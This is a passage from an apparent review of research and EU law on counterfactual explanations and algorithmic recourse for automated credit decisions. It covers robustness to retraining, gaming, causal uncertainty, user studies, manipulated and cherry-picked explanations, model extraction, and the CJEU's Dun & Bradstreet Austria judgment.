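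People need time to follow advice, and lenders retrain their models in the meantime. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) tested advice against models retrained on data from a later period, data from another place, and corrected data. Retraining could invalidate the advice in all three cases. They also proved a lower bound on the probability of invalidation and found a trade-off between reducing that probability and keeping the advice easy to follow.

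Advice that recommends only the smallest sufficient change can fail when the model changes. In the loan example, the closest counterfactual puts the applicant exactly on the threshold. If retraining lowers the weight on income from 0.1 to 0.09, an income of £46,000 gives her a score of 5.34 and the lender refuses her.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, responded with a method called ROAR. It searches for the change that does best under the least favourable model within some range of the present one. If the weight on income might fall to 0.09 but no lower, robust advice would be to earn about £51,100. They proved a limit on how much more robust advice can ask of applicants, and their advice performed well on real and synthetic data. But the range is a guess about the future, and the applicant must earn £5,100 more than the present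 model requires. The 2017 suggestions, a model frozen for her or a contractual promise of the loan, would shift this burden to the lender, who might have to lend to someone its new model rates as a poor risk. Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari first posted another method for this problem in October 2024 and updated their paper in April 2026.

### Better scores and better borrowers

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, pointed out that a person who follows advice may raise her score without improving what the score predicts. A credit model uses whatever was correlated with repayment in past data, whether or not it helps anyone repay. Some of the lists of changes that Ustun and colleagues computed from German credit records include borrowing less, over a shorter period, and getting a telephone. A smaller loan is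 easier to repay, but it is hard to see how a telephone would help.

This problem can give lenders a reason to retrain their models. If many applicants get telephones to qualify for loans, having one stops being a sign of a reliable borrower. Barocas and colleagues noted that lenders' explanations could change borrowers' behaviour enough to require retraining. König and colleagues would recommend only changes that improve the real outcome as well as the prediction. An applicant might then miss the easiest route to approval, but approval would benefit her little if she could not repay the loan.

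When applicants raise their scores this way on purpose, lenders call it gaming. Barocas and colleagues see it as another result of the gap between inputs and actions, since the lender expects applicants to change an input one way and they find another. Ustun and colleagues suggested a way to measure the incentive for gaming. An auditor computes how much effort an applicant would need to get approved by changing only inputs that affect creditworthiness, such as income, then repeats the calculation with changes to something easy to manipulate, such as social media presence, also allowed. If approval takes much less effort in the second calculation, applicants have an incentive to manipulate their inputs.

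### Personal limits and uncertain causes

Most of these methods use one list of actionable inputs for everybody. Budde and colleagues examined what happens when each person has their own list. They propose asking people, before computing any advice, which inputs they cannot change and how hard they would find it to change the others. They tested the effect on simulated loan applicants with known causal equations. Applicants could in principle change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration, but Budde and colleagues ruled out some of these at random for each applicant.

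They compared an exact search, which accepted only plausible states, with a neural network trained to give advice quickly. For the network, a recommended state is plausible if it is at least as likely in the data as the person's present state.

| Inputs each person can change | Exact search: advice that wins approval | Neural network: advice that wins approval | Neural network: plausible advice |
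|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The network seems to help nearly everyone, but it increasingly does so by recommending unusual combinations of values. The exact search does not recommend such combinations, so it finds no advice for most people who can change only one thing. Budde and colleagues had no representative data on what real people can change, so these percentages are not estimates for real borrowers. The decline is still a serious problem for the idea that a lender can give every rejected applicant a way to get approved. In a further simulation, race had no effect on income or any other input, but it affected which inputs people could change. This alone produced racial gaps in how hard the advice was to follow. An audit that assumed everyone could change the same inputs would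 miss those gaps.

Causal knowledge is the other weak point. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, note that recovering the causal relations among inputs is not always feasible, and that some researchers use plausibility as a substitute. Several causal graphs, which are diagrams of which variables affect which, can fit the same data equally well. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, work with all the graphs that fit. In their mortgage example, savings may reduce debt or debt may prevent saving. The least demanding action under each graph fails under the other, but a slightly more demanding one that changes both savings and debt succeeds under both. The invented applicant faces the same difficulty. If savings affect income and not the reverse, a £10,670 rise in income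 leaves her savings at £2,000 and her score at 5.27.

Li and colleagues tested two rules on simulated data with 20 variables and 20 candidate graphs, and they knew which graph was true. The strict rule required an action to succeed under every graph. It produced advice for 341 of 1,000 people, and the advice worked for 251 of them. The relaxed rule required success under 16 of the 20 graphs. It produced advice for 436 people but worked for only 184, so the number who received advice that failed rose from 90 to 252. All 436 recommendations had passed a fresh check against the fitted models. The check could not detect the failures because the relaxed rule allows an action to fail under four graphs, and the true graph could be one of them.

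The relaxed rule worked better for simulated loan applicants who could not add to their savings directly. With eight candidate graphs, the strict rule produced advice for 19 of 1,000 applicants. Requiring success under half of the graphs raised this to 202, and more people received advice that worked. The better rule for applicants therefore depends on what they can change and how the candidate graphs differ. A real lender would have to choose a rule without knowing the true graph. Both rules also assume that the true graph is among the candidates and that no unmeasured variable affects several of the inputs.

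## 2020 to 2026: whether people can understand and contest decisions this way

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell expected laypeople to find counterfactuals easy to understand, but they did not test this. Few of the researchers who built on their method ran user tests either. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) reviewed 100 methods of generating counterfactuals and found user tests for only 21%. Only seven papers had compared methods in user tests.

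Most papers relied instead on computed measures, such as the distance between a counterfactual and the original inputs. Keane and colleagues knew of no study confirming which distance function matches people's sense of closeness. They also cited experiments in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes well above those with one. The 2017 paper recommended a distance function that tends to produce as few changes as possible.

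### User studies

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group saw the model's prediction with no explanation. The other three groups also saw one explanation each: scores for how much each feature of the house mattered, an ordinary counterfactual with a single value for each feature, or an "interval" counterfactual with a range of values for each.

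People who saw intervals made better estimates than those who saw no explanation. Those who saw ordinary counterfactuals also did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.079). Röber and colleagues then took away the predictions and explanations and asked participants what the model would predict for new houses. No group did better than any other. This seems the better test of understanding, because people who had learned how the model worked should have been able to anticipate its predictions. In the first task, they could improve their estimates just by staying close to the model's figure. The study found no significant difference between the kinds of explanation, so it does not establish that intervals work better than single values, although Röber and colleagues call intervals superior.

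In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants who received counterfactuals understood the AI's information less well than those who received no explanation. They also understood their explanations less well than participants whose explanations listed the important features. Even so, six participants described counterfactuals as helpful and easy to read. In earlier experiments, as summarised by Röber and colleagues, people fairly consistently reported that counterfactuals were useful, but only some studies found that counterfactuals improved their performance.

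In both studies, people used an AI system to judge a house or a loan. A rejected applicant might do better than these participants, because she knows her own circumstances and has more reason to pay attention. She might also read too much into the explanation, for example by assuming that an income even higher than the one it gives would also be enough. To prevent such mistakes, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that each counterfactual come with a card stating an interpretation that holds for the model being explained.

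### Misleading counterfactuals

Even an applicant who fully understands her counterfactual depends on whoever produced it. The search method proposed in 2017 can stop at a local minimum, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* how a dishonest lender could exploit this. They trained neural networks on which the search found similarly demanding changes for rejected men and rejected women, so an auditor comparing the two groups would think the model treated them alike. But if the lender first made a small fixed adjustment to the men's inputs, such as adding half a year to a man's age, the search found much less demanding changes that would lead to approval.

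On German credit records, the adjustment roughly halved how far men's inputs had to change. The advantage reached a factor of 20 on data about crime in American communities, which had 99 numerical inputs, compared with seven in the credit data. The manipulated networks were about as accurate as unmanipulated ones. Starting the search from random values cut the 20-fold advantage to about fourfold, and the 2017 paper's practice of keeping the best of several random starts should reduce it further. Slack and colleagues also recommended simpler models and searches over fewer inputs.

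A lender can mislead people without changing the model, because most rejected applicants have many valid counterfactuals and the lender chooses which to send. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found that even an outside auditor with full access to the explanation procedure may fail to detect a biased choice. Counterfactuals chosen without bias already vary so much in distance, plausibility and number of changes that cherry-picked ones are hard to distinguish. This problem is harder than the one Slack and colleagues found, because a better search would not solve it.

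### Copying a model from its counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell told businesses in 2017 that counterfactuals would reveal few trade secrets if each person received a reasonable number. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, tested what an outsider could learn from a larger number. They submitted inputs to a model, collected its results and counterfactuals, and trained a copy on both. Each query gave them an example from each side of the model's decision boundary. With 250 queries, the copies agreed with the originals about 90% of the time on three standard datasets. The attacker in this test knew what the training data looked like. Without that knowledge, agreement was about 84% after 1,000 queries on the one dataset they tried.

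Later attacks copy some kinds of model exactly. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes such an attack on decision trees and combinations of trees, which works if the counterfactuals are the closest possible. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows that a few well-chosen queries are enough to copy a linear model.

The invented lender from the earlier examples shows why linear models are so easy to reconstruct from counterfactuals. It in effect approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings plus twice their years in the job is at least 58, with the money in thousands of pounds. Each exact counterfactual is a point where this total equals 58. Three points fix a plane, so three rejected applicants with suitably different savings and job histories could work out the whole rule by comparing their letters, if they knew that it was linear and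 which inputs it used. With the unweighted squared distance, one letter would be enough, because the changes it lists are proportional to the weights.

A limit per person therefore does little to protect a simple model. It helps more with complex models, but Aïvodji and colleagues point out that an attacker can open several accounts and that the attacker's queries look like those of ordinary users. Using hundreds of false identities would be much harder with mortgage applications than with a free online quotation service.

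### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

While researchers were testing the method, Austrian courts were hearing a dispute over a phone contract. A mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company objected that the information was a trade secret, but lost in court in 2019.

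CK still had no information beyond her score and the company's statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit standing was very good, which did not fit with the refusal. When she tried to have the 2019 decision enforced, a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15 of the GDPR requires. It also asked whether CK had to be able to check it, and what should happen if the information contained trade secrets.

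On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that a person can require the controller to give a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a result by automated means. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

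The court described Article 15 as giving people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right. For a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This describes a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment doesn't use the term. The passage is not among the formal rulings at the end of the judgment, and it leaves the choice to the national court. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU similarly said that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

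The judgment contradicts the main legal claim behind the 2017 proposal, that the GDPR contains no binding right to have an individual decision explained. The CJEU found such a right in Article 15, as Selbst and Powles had argued. The court also held that the main purpose of the information Article 15 requires is to let people express their view and contest the decision. The 2017 paper had found no duty to give people the information they needed to do this. Its narrower point, that Recital 71 does not itself create rights, still stands because the court used the recital only to interpret Article 15.

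The court was much more favorable to the practical part of the 2017 proposal. It agreed that people need an explanation they can understand more than they need the algorithm, and it named a counterfactual as one way to provide it. But a single counterfactual may not be enough, because the explanation has to let a person understand which of her data the system used. A counterfactual that mentions only her income does not tell a loan applicant that the lender also considered her savings.

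### Other EU rules

The GDPR right to an explanation still applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, one of the conditions that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted controllers to drop. The CJEU has read this condition broadly. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, under which a credit score from an outside agency can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

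The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive largely removes the condition for consumer loans. Under Article 18(8), if a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing, the consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, so the courts have had almost no time to interpret it.

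Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation when a decision affecting them relies on certain high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Górski argues that Article 86 does not cover consumer credit, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay the Act's main duties for high-risk systems and reword Article 22 of the GDPR.

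None of these provisions requires counterfactuals. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated explanation methods on properties that the AI Act's duties call for. They gave the counterfactual software DiCE 5 out of 5 for including only inputs that affect the result, but 1 for stability, partly because its search starts from random values. These scores are expert judgments, not measurements. Instability would be awkward in a dispute because two nearly identical applicants could receive quite different explanations.

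### Grounds for a challenge

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) ask whether a counterfactual helps a person challenge a decision. They define contestability as giving her information she can use as grounds for demanding that the decision be revoked. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. They consider three kinds of faulty decision.

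The right counterfactual can be powerful evidence of discrimination. Suppose a company's software rejects a job applicant who is a woman and not white. With the same record, a white woman or a man of the applicant's race would also have been rejected, but a white man would have been offered an interview. Testing race and sex separately would miss this. With two such characteristics there are three combinations of changes to check, and with five there are 31, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value.

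Advice on how to succeed next time would not reveal the problem either. The applicant might learn that another year of experience would have secured an interview, which may be useful. But people usually cannot change the characteristics that matter most in a discrimination claim, so recourse methods leave them out. One counterfactual will therefore rarely both help the applicant succeed next time and reveal discrimination. Huang and Grote add that the applicant should be able to rely on the counterfactual about a white man even if another counterfactual is closer to the original inputs, because any measure of closeness is open to dispute.

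A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. In their example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that his risk would not be high if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him grounds to object, provided he knows enough medicine to see the mistake.

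The third kind is a plain error, such as an outdated debt figure in a mortgage application. A counterfactual reveals the error only if it happens to mention that figure. Huang and Grote think the bank should simply show the applicant her record and ask whether it is correct. This weakens the 2017 paper's argument that counterfactuals help people find errors in their data, except perhaps for someone with a very long record. The CJEU likewise held that people can check their data under the general right of access, separately from the right to an explanation.

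If an applicant disputes a rejection, the organisation has a reason to send them the counterfactual about experience and withhold the one about race and sex. In 2025 Sullivan and Kasirzadeh called it "explanation hacking" when a decision-maker selects the explanations that serve its own interests. They propose giving people the explanation that best helps them understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that race may be grounds for contesting a rejection even when it is not the main reason for it.

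Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. An applicant could ask directly what would have happened to a white man with the same record. Huang and Grote accept that this costs money and that unlimited questions could let outsiders reconstruct the model, so the limit has to balance people's interest in asking questions against these concerns.

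The findings on copying suggest that the limit on queries could be fairly high if the system answers only yes or no. Such an answer gives the result for one set of inputs, while a computed counterfactual also gives a point near the decision boundary. When Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on results alone, it agreed with the original only 81% of the time on one dataset, even after 8,059 queries. A supervisory authority could also ask the questions itself if a company claimed that the answers would reveal trade secrets.

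### Legal reasons instead of technical ones

Górski doubts that any technical explanation is enough for a consumer. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. Nobody expects a judge to describe what happened in their brain, but a judge must set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them. A judge who relies on an expert cannot just report that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should similarly give the applicant reasons based on the facts of her case, the law and the contract. Otherwise, he argues, the right to an explanation is a "regulatory fiction", because companies can comply with it without helping anyone.

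Górski's evidence comes largely from people who struggled with other techniques. In his earlier research, lawyers were unsure what to make of passages in which software had highlighted the parts that most affected its classification. A defender of counterfactuals can argue that this finding does not apply to them, because a counterfactual is an ordinary sentence. Górski himself gives the example of an applicant who learns that the bank would have approved her if she were 50 or younger, and accepts that she could use this knowledge in legal proceedings.

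A defender can also answer that a written justification may be persuasive but false. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, while acknowledging that they sometimes present false information as fact. An auditor can check a counterfactual by running the altered inputs through the model, but has no equally simple way to test whether a bank's stated reasons produced the score. In CK's case, for example, the company's account of her credit standing contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract.

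Górski's objection is stronger when the model works as intended and the applicant disputes the policy behind it. If a lender refuses her because she has been in her job for only four years, she can learn from a counterfactual that 12 years would have been enough. But to argue that four years should be enough for a loan of that size, she needs to know why the lender uses the criterion at all.
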